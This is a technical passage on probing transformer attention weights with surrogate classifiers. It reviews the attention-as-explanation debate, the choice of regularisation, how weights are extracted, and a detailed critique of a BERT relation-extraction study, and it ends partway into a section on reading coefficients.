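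The attention vector makes it possible to use an ordinary classifier instead. Coenen and colleagues' classifier detected grammatical dependencies with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 77% for Clark and colleagues' surrogate, but its task was easier. It was given equal numbers of linked and unlinked word pairs, whereas Clark and colleagues' surrogate had to choose among all the other words in the sentence. In a sentence of 20 words, a typical word has a direct grammatical link to about two of the other 19. A classifier that wrongly accepted 14% of the remaining 17 would produce two or three false links for every word.

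For a semantic relation, the full attention vector is usually a better starting point than a single head, because there is no reason to expect one head to capture the relation alone. If the model can attend in both directions, it is worth adding the reverse direction, because hypernymy is asymmetric and a head may mark it from the general word to the specific one.

### The dispute over attention

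Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights generally don't explain a network's predictions, and the question has been controversial since. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word after another, with a single attention mechanism on top. They reasoned that if attention shows which words are responsible for a prediction, then other measures of importance should also pick out the words with high weights, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

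Neither was reliably true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a standard measure of importance, which estimates how much a small change to each word would affect the prediction, averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". With an alternative set that highlighted "was", the network gave the same probability that the review was negative.

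In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the evidence about correlations convincing but rejected the argument based on alternative attention weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights jointly with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, which does not show that any network would learn to produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

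Their experiments had mixed results. When they forced a network to attend equally to every word, its F1 score on two news-classification tasks fell by less than 0.01, so attention was barely needed and those tasks could not settle the question. In another experiment, they gave the attention weights of a trained recurrent network to a simpler model that processed each word separately. When identifying patients with diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler model scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with the recurrent network's weights. The recurrent network's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

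Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they were trying to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. Finding that a head has learned a grammatical relation is important even if the network doesn't always use that head in a later task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes a compatible position, recommending that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered use methods designed to measure that instead of attention.

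This reply is a good defence of using surrogates to find decodable information, but not of the stronger claims that researchers often go on to make. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. Jain and Wallace's objection also applies again if someone takes a large coefficient for a head as a sign that BERT relies on that head.

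Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, raise a different problem, which affects even the modest aim of finding out what a network has learned. They trained small transformers on a Dyck language, a set of strings of correctly nested brackets in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to track the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An obvious way is to attend to that bracket, and some earlier studies had found attention heads that did.

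Wen and colleagues proved that this pattern is unnecessary. Under some simplifying assumptions, a network needs each matched pair of brackets to cancel out, because a closed pair has no effect on what comes next. A two-layer transformer can achieve this even if it attends equally to every earlier token. Its attention weights then contain no information about the bracket structure, and it solves the task through its value vectors and later calculations. Networks with fixed equal attention learned the task with over 99% accuracy.

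Ordinary training did not favour the readable pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starting points on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns on one test string differed by 2.20 on average, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns.

These are tiny networks trained on an artificial language, and BERT may be more consistent. Even so, the proof implies that if a surrogate trained on attention weights fails to predict hypernyms, the network may still hold the information in its value vectors or elsewhere. Researchers should therefore test hidden states before concluding that the knowledge is missing. And if attention patterns can differ this much between networks trained on the same data, a claim about a particular head in BERT may not hold for a copy trained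 from different initial weights.

### Choosing the surrogate

Logistic regression is the usual choice for attention weights. It is easy to inspect because it has one coefficient per head, and it has little capacity to memorise examples. It also suits attention weights because each one comes from multiplying the query of one token by the key of another, so the network has already compared the two words and the surrogate only has to combine the results.

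Hidden states are different. Suppose a researcher joins the hidden states of two words into one list and gives it to a logistic regression. The logit is then a score for the first word plus a score for the second plus a constant, and no choice of coefficients can make it sensitive to how the words fit together. Writing *z* for the logit, it is always true that

$$z(\text{raven, bird}) + z(\text{hammer, tool}) = z(\text{raven, tool}) + z(\text{hammer, bird})$$

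if each word keeps the same hidden state in both pairs. The surrogate should give positive logits to the two true pairs on the left and negative logits to the two false pairs on the right, which is impossible if the sums are equal. A surrogate for hidden states therefore needs some way to combine the two vectors, such as a bilinear surrogate, which multiplies them together, or a small neural network. In real text the hidden states change with context, which can relax this limit, but a surrogate should not have to depend on that.

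Even a logistic regression can fit accidents in the training data when it has hundreds of inputs. Regularisation reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large coefficients. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{m} \log p_m + \lambda \sum_{k} \beta_k^2$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label of example *m*, β<sub>k</sub> is the coefficient of head *k*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the L2 penalty, which Coenen and colleagues used. The L1 penalty replaces β<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> with the absolute value of β<sub>k</sub>, and it sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

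The choice of penalty affects which heads appear to matter. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often behave alike. Suppose two heads always have identical weights and together need a total coefficient of 4. Under L2, giving all of it to one head produces a penalty of 4<sup>2</sup> = 16, while dividing it equally produces 2<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup> = 8, so the fitted surrogate splits it equally. Under L1, the penalty is 4 either way, so the surrogate may keep one head and drop the other, and a reader could wrongly conclude that only one carries the information.

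L1 can still make a large surrogate much easier to read. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained logistic regressions on attention to detect a model's false answers. On Llama 3.2 3B, the L1 penalty kept between 38 and 228 of the 6,720 inputs, depending on the dataset, with about the same performance. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) describes a sensible way to guard against arbitrary selections. It divides the training data into five parts, fits an L1 surrogate five times, and keeps only the heads with nonzero coefficients in at least four of the fits. It then trains an L2 surrogate on those heads.

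Some heads give most word pairs tiny weights, so they need very large coefficients to have any effect, and the penalty would suppress them for that reason alone. Dividing each head's weights by their standard deviation before training solves this. The researcher also has to choose λ using a separate set of examples. If that set shares words with the training set, the choice will tend to favour a surrogate that memorises words.

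More flexible surrogates are worth considering when they clearly outperform logistic regression on new words. Clark and colleagues' word-dependent coefficients raised accuracy from 61% to 77%, but they left no head with a fixed coefficient that a person can read. If the embeddings have 300 numbers each, a common size, they also increase the surrogate's adjustable numbers from 288 to 172,800. Semantic relations pose a worse problem, because the embeddings of "raven" and "bird" already contain much information about the words' meanings. The surrogate could predict the relation from that information, using the attention weights only to pass it through. Word-dependent coefficients are much safer in studies of grammar.

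A decision tree avoids this problem because it uses only the attention weights. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the weight in head 12 is above 0.3, and each result determines the next test. It can therefore capture combinations that logistic regression can't, such as a high weight in one head that counts only when the weight in another is low. A tree with three levels of tests has at most eight outcomes and is easy to read, but deeper trees quickly become hard to follow. A small change in the training data can also alter the first test and everything below it. A shallow tree is worth using if it beats logistic regression and keeps testing the same heads when the researcher trains it on different samples.

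### Recording the attention weights

The surrogate needs one attention weight per head for each pair of words, but the network computes weights between tokens. Clark and colleagues found that BERT split about 8% of the words in their data into several tokens. They summed the attention to a split word's tokens and averaged the attention from them. For example, suppose "goldfinch" consists of two tokens. If the attention weights from "bird" to those tokens are 0.2 and 0.1, the weight from "bird" to "goldfinch" is their sum, 0.3. If the weights from the tokens to "bird" are 0.4 and 0.2, the weight from "goldfinch" to "bird" is their average, 0.3. This rule keeps the total attention from each word at 1.

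The same rule works for longer stretches of text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) uses it to measure how strongly a question attends to a whole document. A researcher who merges pieces should check that split words are equally common among the true and false pairs, because rare words are more likely to be split, and summing weights over several pieces may give them systematically higher values.

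Another complication is that much attention goes to tokens with little meaning, known as attention sinks. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of all attention goes to the separator, a marker at the end of each text. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to do. For instance, in the head that links direct objects to verbs, most words that are not nouns attend to the separator. Two findings support this idea. From the fifth layer on, small changes in attention to the separator hardly affect BERT's output, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributes little despite its large weights.

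Sinks can make the weights between words very small. Suppose the weight from "ravens" is 0.80 on the separator and 0.10 on "birds". Leaving out the separator and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would raise the weight on "birds" to 0.50, but it would also discard the 0.80, which may be informative because it could mean that the head detected no relation to mark. It is safer to keep the original weights and add the weight on the sink as a separate input, then check whether the surrogate still works without that input.

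GPT-style models use a causal mask to block attention to later tokens, so word order determines which attention weight between two words is available. In "Ravens are birds", the only weight between the nouns runs from "birds" to "ravens", while in "birds such as ravens" it runs from "ravens" to "birds". Mixing these patterns without recording the word order would combine two different measurements in the same input. In GPT-2, a researcher can also compute the scores that the mask hides, although the network never uses them. The mask also makes weights depend on position, because later tokens divide their attention among more tokens, so true and false pairs should appear at similar positions.

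Many recent models save memory by having groups of attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and every four heads share one set. Each head still has its own queries and therefore its own attention weights, so an attention vector has 1,024 numbers. Heads in the same group are likely to have more similar weights than heads in different groups, which makes the choice between L1 and L2 more important.

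Finally, most current software never stores the attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention process the text in blocks and keep only the heads' outputs. The researcher has to switch to a slower implementation that returns the weights, or save the queries and keys and calculate the weights separately. The slower implementation is fine for short test sentences, but for a text of 1,000 tokens the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the amount grows with the square of the length. Calculating only the rows for the words of interest avoids most of this memory use. Binkowski and colleagues name the need for specialised code as a limitation of their method.

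### Attention surrogates on current models

Researchers still train simple classifiers on attention, but mostly to detect errors in a model's answers. Binkowski and colleagues measured how much attention each token receives from later tokens and gave the largest values from every head to a logistic regression. On seven question datasets, the surrogate for Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.78 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses logistic regression, with measures of how widely a model spreads its attention. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) looks for unsupported words in an answer, using attention from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

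These studies show that a simple surrogate can extract useful information from attention in current models. They reveal almost nothing about word meaning, because their inputs describe the overall shape of the attention and leave out which words attend to which. Binkowski and colleagues even sort the values by size, which removes the information about which token each value came from.

Recent work on semantic relations has mostly moved to other signals. Diera and Scherp used hidden states, along with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. Popovič and Färber used head contributions, which are closer to the signals in older studies of attention but include the value vectors. They studied factual relations instead of hypernyms, and their results varied greatly between relations. When the surrogate classified examples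 into 16 relations on Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score was 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to and 40% for "part of", which is closer to the general lexical relations in WordNet.

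## A complete example: extracting factual relations from BERT's attention

Chizhikova and colleagues applied the whole method, from raw text to conclusions about BERT, so their study shows how the choices of property, signal and surrogate work together in practice. Their program for extracting facts from sentences is deliberately naive, because the simpler it is, the more of its success must come from BERT.

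Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, had already extracted facts from attention without training anything. Their program starts at a noun and repeatedly moves to the later word with the largest attention weight until it reaches another noun. In "Dylan is a songwriter", it moves from "Dylan" to "is" (0.3), then to "songwriter" (0.4), and returns the triple (Dylan, is, songwriter) with a score of 0.7. On a standard test of fact extraction, the BERT-base version reached an F1 score of 28.8%, slightly better than a conventional tool's 27.1%. But the search needs a single weight for each pair of words, so Wang and colleagues merged all the heads into one. Chizhikova and colleagues kept the triples but replaced the search with two logistic regressions that take each head's weights as separate inputs.

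### From a sentence to 864 numbers

The training data came from *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), a collection of Wikidata triples automatically matched to sentences from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Chizhikova and colleagues took a sample balanced across 95 relations, such as capital, mother and place of burial.

Each example has a head, a tail and a relation word. In "Moscow is the capital of Russia", the head is "Russia", the tail is "Moscow" and the relation word is "capital". Russia is the head because Wikidata records a capital as a property of the country. The label is P36, Wikidata's identifier for the capital relation.

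Chizhikova and colleagues kept a fact only if the sentence had a separate word for its relation, which made the labels more reliable. Elsahar and colleagues paid people to check 2,600 of their matches. Of the "capital" labels, 40% were correct when the matching rule required only that a sentence mention both entities, and all were correct when the sentence also had to contain a name for the relation. But this requirement also makes the relation much easier to guess, which matters for interpreting the results.

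The program first lists every plausible triple in a new sentence. A standard language toolkit finds the noun groups. A head or tail must be a noun group or a pronoun, and a relation word must be a noun group or a verb. "Moscow is the capital of Russia" has three noun groups and one verb. There are six ways to choose a head and a tail, and each leaves two choices of relation word, which gives 12 candidates. Only (Russia, Moscow, capital) is right. The wrong ones include (Moscow, Russia, capital), which would make Russia the capital of Moscow, and (capital, Moscow, is), which is meaningless.

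BERT then processes the sentence, and the program collects the attention weights among the three words of each candidate. Three words form six ordered pairs:

- "Russia" to "Moscow" and "Moscow" to "Russia"
- "Russia" to "capital" and "capital" to "Russia"
- "Moscow" to "capital" and "capital" to "Moscow"

With 144 heads, this gives 6 × 144 = 864 numbers. When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the program averages the pieces' weights in both directions, whereas Clark and colleagues summed the attention that the pieces receive. Averaging makes split words appear to receive less attention than whole ones. Because rare words are split more often, this gives the surrogates a clue to how rare a word is.

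### The detector and the labeller

One logistic regression, which can be called the detector, predicts whether a candidate is a fact that the sentence states. Chizhikova and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of true triples from T-REx and random triples from the same sentences. The other, the labeller, predicts which of the 95 relations a true triple expresses. In the usual form of such a classifier, each relation *r* has its own list of 864 coefficients β<sub>r</sub> and its own intercept *b<sub>r</sub>*, and the probability of the relation is

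$$p(r \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\beta_r \cdot x + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(\beta_{r'} \cdot x + b_{r'})}$$

where *x* is the list of 864 attention weights. The detector has 865 adjustable numbers and the labeller has 95 × 865 = 82,175. No one can read that many coefficients one by one, even though each has a simple meaning.

If everything works, the detector gives (Russia, Moscow, capital) a high probability and rejects the other 11 candidates, and the labeller assigns P36. The program drops a triple if either classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

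Separating the two steps also helps with interpretation. On their conference poster, Chizhikova and colleagues explain that the detector tests whether a simple linear model can generalise from what attention encodes, while the labeller tests whether attention distinguishes relations that are close in meaning. Both did well on triples held back from training:

| Network | Detector, accuracy | Labeller, F1 |
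|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 0.902 | 0.863 |
| Untrained BERT | 0.498 | 0.018 |

Guessing would give the detector 0.5 and the labeller about 0.01, so the surrogates learned almost nothing from the untrained network. (Elsewhere in the paper, the detector's accuracy appears as 0.86.)

These tests were fairly easy, however. A random triple from the same sentence is often as meaningless as (capital, Moscow, is), so the detector could reject many false examples without identifying which facts the sentence states. The labeller received only true triples, so it never had to identify cases with no relation. Some triples labelled false were actually true, because T-REx misses facts. Chizhikova and colleagues noticed this and accepted that it would distort the detector's training somewhat.

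### Why the program fails on raw text

When the program had to find facts in raw sentences by itself, its best F1 score was 0.176. Its precision, the share of extracted triples that were correct, was 13.5%, and its recall, the share of annotated facts that it found, was 27.9%. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased precision only to 16.9% and reduced recall to 17.8%.

This looks like a contradiction, but a detector with 90% accuracy should be expected to do badly here. Suppose a sentence has *N* candidates, of which *T* are true, and the detector accepts a share *r* of the true ones and a share *f* of the false ones. Then

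$$\text{precision} = \frac{rT}{rT + f(N-T)}$$

In the balanced test, half the candidates were true, so *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 give a precision of 90%. But sentences of 20 to 40 tokens had 841 candidates on average. If 3 of them are true, the detector accepts 2.7 true triples and 10% of the 838 false ones, which is about 84 false alarms. Precision is then 2.7 / 86.5, or about 3%. (Three is a generous assumption, since T-REx has fewer than two triples per sentence.)

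The precision that Chizhikova and colleagues measured for such sentences was 6.1%. It was higher than 3% partly because their thresholds made the program stricter, at the expense of recall:

| Sentence length in tokens | Average number of candidates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 20 | 43.3% | 48.7% |
| 10 to 20 | 118 | 16.3% | 30.4% |
| 20 to 40 | 841 | 6.1% | 21.8% |
| 40 to 70 | 4,169 | 1.9% | 15.7% |
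| 70 to 100 | 17,601 | 0.6% | 10.1% |
| 100 to 150 | 61,166 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

The row for 20 to 40 tokens shows how hard the task is. With 3 true triples per sentence, a recall of 21.8% means 0.66 correct extractions, and a precision of 6.1% means about 10 wrong ones. The program therefore rejected nearly 99% of the false candidates. To reach a precision of 50% while finding 90% of the facts, it would have to reject 99.7% of the false candidates.

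The detector's probabilities are misleading for the same reason. It learned from data with equal numbers of true and false triples, but in these sentences false triples are about 279 times as common as true ones. Even if its probabilities were perfectly accurate for the balanced data, a candidate would need a score above 0.996 to be more likely true than false, so a threshold of 0.9 is far too low.

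The number of candidates grows roughly with the cube of sentence length, although Chizhikova and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. A sentence with *n* noun groups and *v* verbs has *n*(*n* − 1) choices of head and tail, and *n* − 2 + *v* remaining choices of relation word. The total is therefore *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2 + *v*), and each of these three factors grows in proportion to the length.

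The paper's own figures fit cubic growth well. Using the midpoint of each length range, sentence length rises from 15 to 125 tokens, a factor of 8.3. The cube of 8.3 is about 580, close to the 518-fold rise in the number of candidates. If the number of candidates had grown exponentially at the rate between 15 and 30 tokens, the longest sentences would have had about 200 million candidates instead of 61,166.

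Cubic growth is manageable. For example, a detector could first choose promising pairs of heads and tails and look for a relation word only for those. The later study of Llama 3 and Qwen3 by Popovič and Färber avoids the problem by testing only texts known to express a relation, so their surrogate only had to choose which one. They leave deciding whether a text expresses any relation to future work.

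### Comparison with a purpose-built system

Chizhikova and colleagues compared their program's scores with those of REBEL, a system for extracting facts. Huguet Cabot and Navigli (2021) built REBEL by training BART-large, a pretrained model that generates one text from another, to generate the triples contained in a passage. This training changed the parameters of the whole network, whereas the surrogates left BERT frozen.

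| Measure | Surrogates on T-REx | REBEL on T-REx | Surrogates on DocRED | REBEL on DocRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.312 | 0.276 | 0.208 | 0.503 |
| Precision | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.259 | 0.594 |
| Recall | 0.534 | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.437 |

The surrogates' F1 score on T-REx is higher here than the earlier 0.176 because the program ranked its candidates by the detector's confidence. Ranking probably helps a lot, since the best few candidates in a sentence can be good even when hundreds of others pass a fixed threshold. But recall also rose, from 0.279 to 0.534. Ranking the same accepted triples cannot raise recall, so the thresholds or the test sentences must have changed too.

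The win on T-REx is less impressive than it looks. Chizhikova and colleagues attribute it mainly to pronouns. T-REx links a pronoun such as "he" to the person the article is about, and their program accepts pronouns as heads and tails. REBEL trained on entities that Wikipedia marks with hyperlinks, along with dates and numbers, so it was unlikely to produce triples containing "he". Unlike REBEL, the surrogates had also trained on T-REx.

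DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages whose facts can span several sentences, had the opposite bias. *Document-Level In-Context Few-Shot Relation Extraction via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) points out that the public version of REBEL had been further trained on DocRED's human-labelled examples, which may give it an unfair advantage. The score of 0.503 is close to the 0.471 that Huguet Cabot and Navigli obtained after such training. Both comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how much information BERT's attention contains. The DocRED result mostly confirms that the surrogates produce too many triples.

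### Which attention weights and layers matter

Chizhikova and colleagues then used the program to study BERT. To test which of the six directions of attention the program needed, they first ran it with each of the 2<sup>6</sup> − 1 = 63 non-empty combinations.

Using all six directions worked best, with an F1 score of 0.176 on raw text. The next four combinations each left out one direction and scored between 0.164 and 0.173. None of these four left out the direction from the head to the relation word or the one from the tail to the relation word, so removing either of those lowered the score at least as much as removing any of the other four. The differences are small, though, and the directions clearly overlap in what they contribute.

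The choice of word pair made a larger difference. A program using only the attention from the tail to the relation word did better than one using only the attention between the head and the tail. Chizhikova and colleagues give a convincing reason for this. If the head and tail are both names of people, the attention between them can't easily show whether one is the other's mother, father or spouse, but the relation word can.

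They then tested the layers by setting the attention weights from 11 of the 12 layers to zero in the surrogate's input, leaving 72 of the 864 numbers. Layers 4 and 10 stood out as useful. The result for layer 4 was a surprise because an earlier study by Tenney and colleagues had associated meaning with BERT's upper layers. It also suggests that Wang and colleagues missed useful information by searching only the last layer. BERT itself ran normally throughout these tests, so they show where a surrogate can find information but don't show which layers BERT depends on.

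Chizhikova and colleagues repeated the layer test with hidden states and reported that the early layers were again more informative than the last ones. This is weak support, both because layer 10 is not an early layer and because the labeller's F1 score was above 0.99 with every layer, so the scores differed by less than 0.01.

### Clusters of relations

The labeller's 95 lists of coefficients offer another way to read it. If two relations have similar lists, the labeller looks for them in similar patterns of attention. Chizhikova and colleagues measured the difference between two lists with the cosine distance:

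$$d(\beta_a, \beta_b) = 1 - \frac{\beta_a \cdot \beta_b}{\lVert \beta_a \rVert \, \lVert \beta_b \rVert}$$

This compares the relative sizes of the coefficients and ignores their overall scale. With only two heads, the lists (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a distance of 0, and (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have a distance of 1. Agglomerative clustering then repeatedly joins the two closest relations or groups until all the relations are in one tree.

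Much of the resulting tree makes intuitive sense. Father, mother, spouse and child are next to each other, as are screenwriter, director, author and composer. Tributaries are next to the mouths of rivers. The labeller received no information about which relations were similar, so any such grouping had to come from the attention weights and the examples. Chizhikova and colleagues conclude that the organisation of knowledge in language models is not purely random and that people can interpret it.

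They also merged the closest relations into single classes, and the labeller's F1 score rose from about 0.86 to about 0.93 as the number of classes fell. Merging relations by Wikidata's own hierarchy instead lowered the score. They suggest that Wikidata's categories may not match the way language models treat relations, and that clusters like theirs could inspire better categories.

The rise is close to inevitable, however. The ratio between the probabilities of relations *a* and *b* is

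$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \exp\big((\beta_a - \beta_b) \cdot x + b_a - b_b\big)$$

If the coefficients and intercepts are nearly the same, this ratio is close to 1 for every input, and the labeller can't distinguish the relations. Merging them then turns many of its mistakes into correct answers. The writer, composer and screenwriter relations, which the labeller often confused, are an obvious case.

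The fall in F1 with Wikidata's hierarchy is also ambiguous, because the labeller's score is an average over classes. If two easy relations each score 1.0 and two hard ones each score 0.6, the average is 0.8. Merging the two easy relations lowers it to 0.73, even though the labeller makes no new mistakes. A comparison with random merges would have shown how much of the change in either direction came from the merging itself.

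A later study, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that simple surrogates pick up something coarser than single relations. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-J. For each of 47 relations, they had a linear function that predicts the related object, such as a country, from the model's vector for a subject, such as a city. They then applied each function to the subjects of all the other relations. Some functions gave correct answers over 70% of the time for relations they had not been made for. Christ and colleagues conclude that the functions extract broad properties, such as which country something is from, whether it is a capital city or a dish.

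### No head for a single relation

Chizhikova and colleagues found no head dedicated to a single relation. The labeller recognised each relation from a combination of heads, and it used similar combinations for related relations. This agrees with Kovaleva and colleagues, who had earlier found limited evidence of heads specialising in semantic roles.

Studies of later models seem to disagree. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads" that promote many possible answers of the right kind. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important of these heads raised the scores of soccer, tennis, golf and basketball, and did much the same whichever athlete the prompt named. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) scores heads from 0 to 1 by how well they carry out a given relation. In GPT-2 XL, the best head for mapping a country to its language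 scored 0.75.

But these studies measure what a head writes into the network's vectors, whereas attention weights show only where a head gets its information. A head could attend to every country in the same way and still output each country's language, in which case the 864 attention weights would not reveal its specialty. The finding that no head is devoted to a relation therefore applies only to attention patterns in BERT.

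Even within a surrogate, relations differ in how many heads they need. Popovič and Färber ranked the heads by how much they contributed to each prediction and counted how many of the top heads made up 95% of the total contribution. Relations that needed fewer heads tended to have higher precision. Vague relations did worse, as did relations between entities that are also linked in other ways. Chizhikova and colleagues likewise found that abstract relations such as "has part" were harder than specific ones such as place of burial.

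### What the relation word gives away

The hidden states' score of over 99% may come from how T-REx labels relations, which is a simpler explanation than hidden states holding far more knowledge about relations than attention does. T-REx finds the relation word by looking in the sentence for Wikidata's name for the relation or one of its listed alternatives. In an example by Elsahar and colleagues, a passage about David Bowie names "his mother" and "his father", and the marked relation words are "mother" and "father". In an example on the *T-REx* project page, the words "bordered by" link Andorra to Spain, and the label is Wikidata's relation "shares border with".

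A lookup table from relation words to relations would therefore do very well at the labeller's task. The hidden state of "mother" contains the word "mother", so a surrogate can learn such a table from hidden states, and 99% is about what we should expect. The score shows that hidden states identify words, which was already known. The abstract by Chizhikova and colleagues describes attention as "nearly as expressive" as BERT's output activations, but the gap between 0.863 and over 0.99 is large. It's also not a fair comparison of knowledge, since the hidden states expose the answer, which attention mostly hides.

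This makes the attention result the more informative of the two. An attention weight reveals little about which word is present, yet 864 of them were enough to choose among 95 relations with an F1 score of 0.863. The weights could still contain traces of the relation word, because the same few words recur in both the training and the test triples. Holding back some of each relation's alternative names from training would test this. For example, a surrogate could learn the "capital" relation only from sentences that use that word, then be tested on sentences that use "seat of government".

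Popovič and Färber looked for such shortcuts in their own surrogates. They calculated which words were typical of each relation in the training examples and compared them with the words that contributed most to each prediction. The rank correlation was only about 0.1, and between 5% and 8% of the errors clearly fitted a shortcut based on typical words. This is somewhat reassuring, but nearly half of the evidence for the predicted relations came from words typical of them. Counting errors also misses the main danger, because a surrogate that relies on such words will usually be right.

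The sentences also state the facts, so BERT can process "Moscow is the capital of Russia" without having already learned that fact. A sentence about an invented city and country might well produce similar attention. The study is therefore evidence that attention reflects relations expressed in a text, but this design can't show whether BERT stored those facts in pretraining.

### Entity types and syntax

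Even without the relation word, the kinds of things that a triple connects say a lot about the relation. If the head is a person and the tail is a date, the relation is probably date of birth or date of death. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, measured how much relation classifiers depend on such types. They trained BERT itself on TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with 42 relations, and varied what it could see:

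| What BERT received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence, with names | 0.683 |
| The sentence, with names replaced by types such as "person" | 0.686 |
| The sentence, with names hidden completely | 0.570 |
| Only the two names | 0.466 |
| Only the two types | 0.277 |

Replacing names with types did not lower the score, so most of what the names contributed was their type. Types alone scored only 0.277, but in nearly 80% of TACRED's examples the two entities have no relation, and a model can't tell that from types alone. Chizhikova and colleagues' labeller received only triples with a relation, so types would have helped it more.

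The clusters also suggest that the labeller organised relations by the type of the tail rather than by topic. In the tree, date of birth is beside the date of a building's official opening, and the neighbouring relations are publication date, date of first performance and date of death. Place of birth is in a different group, with place of death and place of burial. If the labeller had organised relations by topic, the date and place of a person's birth would probably be close together.

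Chizhikova and colleagues partly accept this. They say the clusters probably depend on two factors, the types of the head and tail and the grammatical relations between the three words. Some of BERT's attention heads link verbs to their objects, for example, and the labeller receives the weights of every attention head. It could learn that one relation usually appears as a noun followed by "of", as in "the capital of Russia", and another as a verb followed by "in", as in "born in Brixton". They found no link between how well the program extracted a triple and how far apart its words were grammatically, but distance does not capture the type of construction, and they say the role of syntax needs more work.

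The labeller often confused writer, composer and screenwriter, which all connect a work to a person and which sentences tend to express in the same way ("written by", "composed by"). Types and syntax hardly distinguish these relations, so a surrogate has to rely on what the relation words mean. Still, types and syntax can't explain all of the labeller's results, because it also had to separate place of birth from place of death and place of burial, and an average of 0.863 would be unlikely if it failed on all such groups. But the average also includes easy distinctions, such as telling a birthplace from a record label, so only a score within groups of matching types would show how much meaning the attention weights add.

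## Reading the trained surrogate's weights

Once a surrogate predicts well, the researcher has to find out what it learned, which for a logistic regression means reading its coefficients. Chizhikova and colleagues compared whole lists of coefficients to find clusters of relations in BERT. Researchers more often look at one attention head at a time and infer from a large coefficient that the head carries the relation, but this inference can be badly wrong even when the surrogate is accurate.

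Charpentier, Cugliari and Guille (2024), in *Exploring Semantics in Pretrained Language Model Attention*, read a surrogate's weights one attention head at a time. They took their labels from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs, which represent the meaning of sentences. For "The dog chased the cat", the graph links the chasing to the dog with the label ARG0, roughly the one who acts, and to the cat with the label ARG1, roughly the one acted on. They sorted 375,335 pairs of tokens into 18 classes, including one for other relations and one for pairs with no relation.

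The network was RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design but more pretraining. For each pair, the surrogate received 288 scores, one for each of the 144 heads in each direction, taken before the softmax turns them into attention weights. The surrogate's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy on each class averaged over the classes, was 0.62, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. Agent-like roles were the easiest to recognise, with an F1 score of 0.74.

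### What one coefficient means

A surrogate with 18 classes has 18 coefficients for every score, which work as they do in the labeller for BERT's relations. If score *k* rises by 1 and the other 287 scores stay the same, the log-odds of class *a* against class *b* (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) change by β<sub>a,k</sub> − β<sub>b,k</sub>, the difference between the two classes' coefficients for that score. For example, one head's score might have coefficients of 3 for agent, 2 for patient and 1 for "no relation". Raising that score by 1 would add 1 to the log-odds of agent against patient, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. It would add 2 to the log-odds of agent against "no relation", which multiplies those odds by about 7.4.

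The predictions depend only on the differences between the classes' coefficients, so subtracting 2 from all three, which gives 1, 0 and −1, doesn't change any prediction. But someone who looked at the patient coefficient alone would conclude from the original list that the head favours patients, and from the new list that it has nothing to do with them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) mentions that the coefficients can be shifted this way and suggests centring them by subtracting their average over the classes. An L2 penalty does this automatically, because the centred version has the smallest sum of squares.

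A centred coefficient compares one class with the average of all classes, so it still does not show whether a higher score makes that class more probable. In the example, a higher score makes patient less probable when its main rival is agent, but more probable when its main rival is "no relation". Reporting a coefficient as a contrast between two named classes is safer.

### Heads that signal "no relation"

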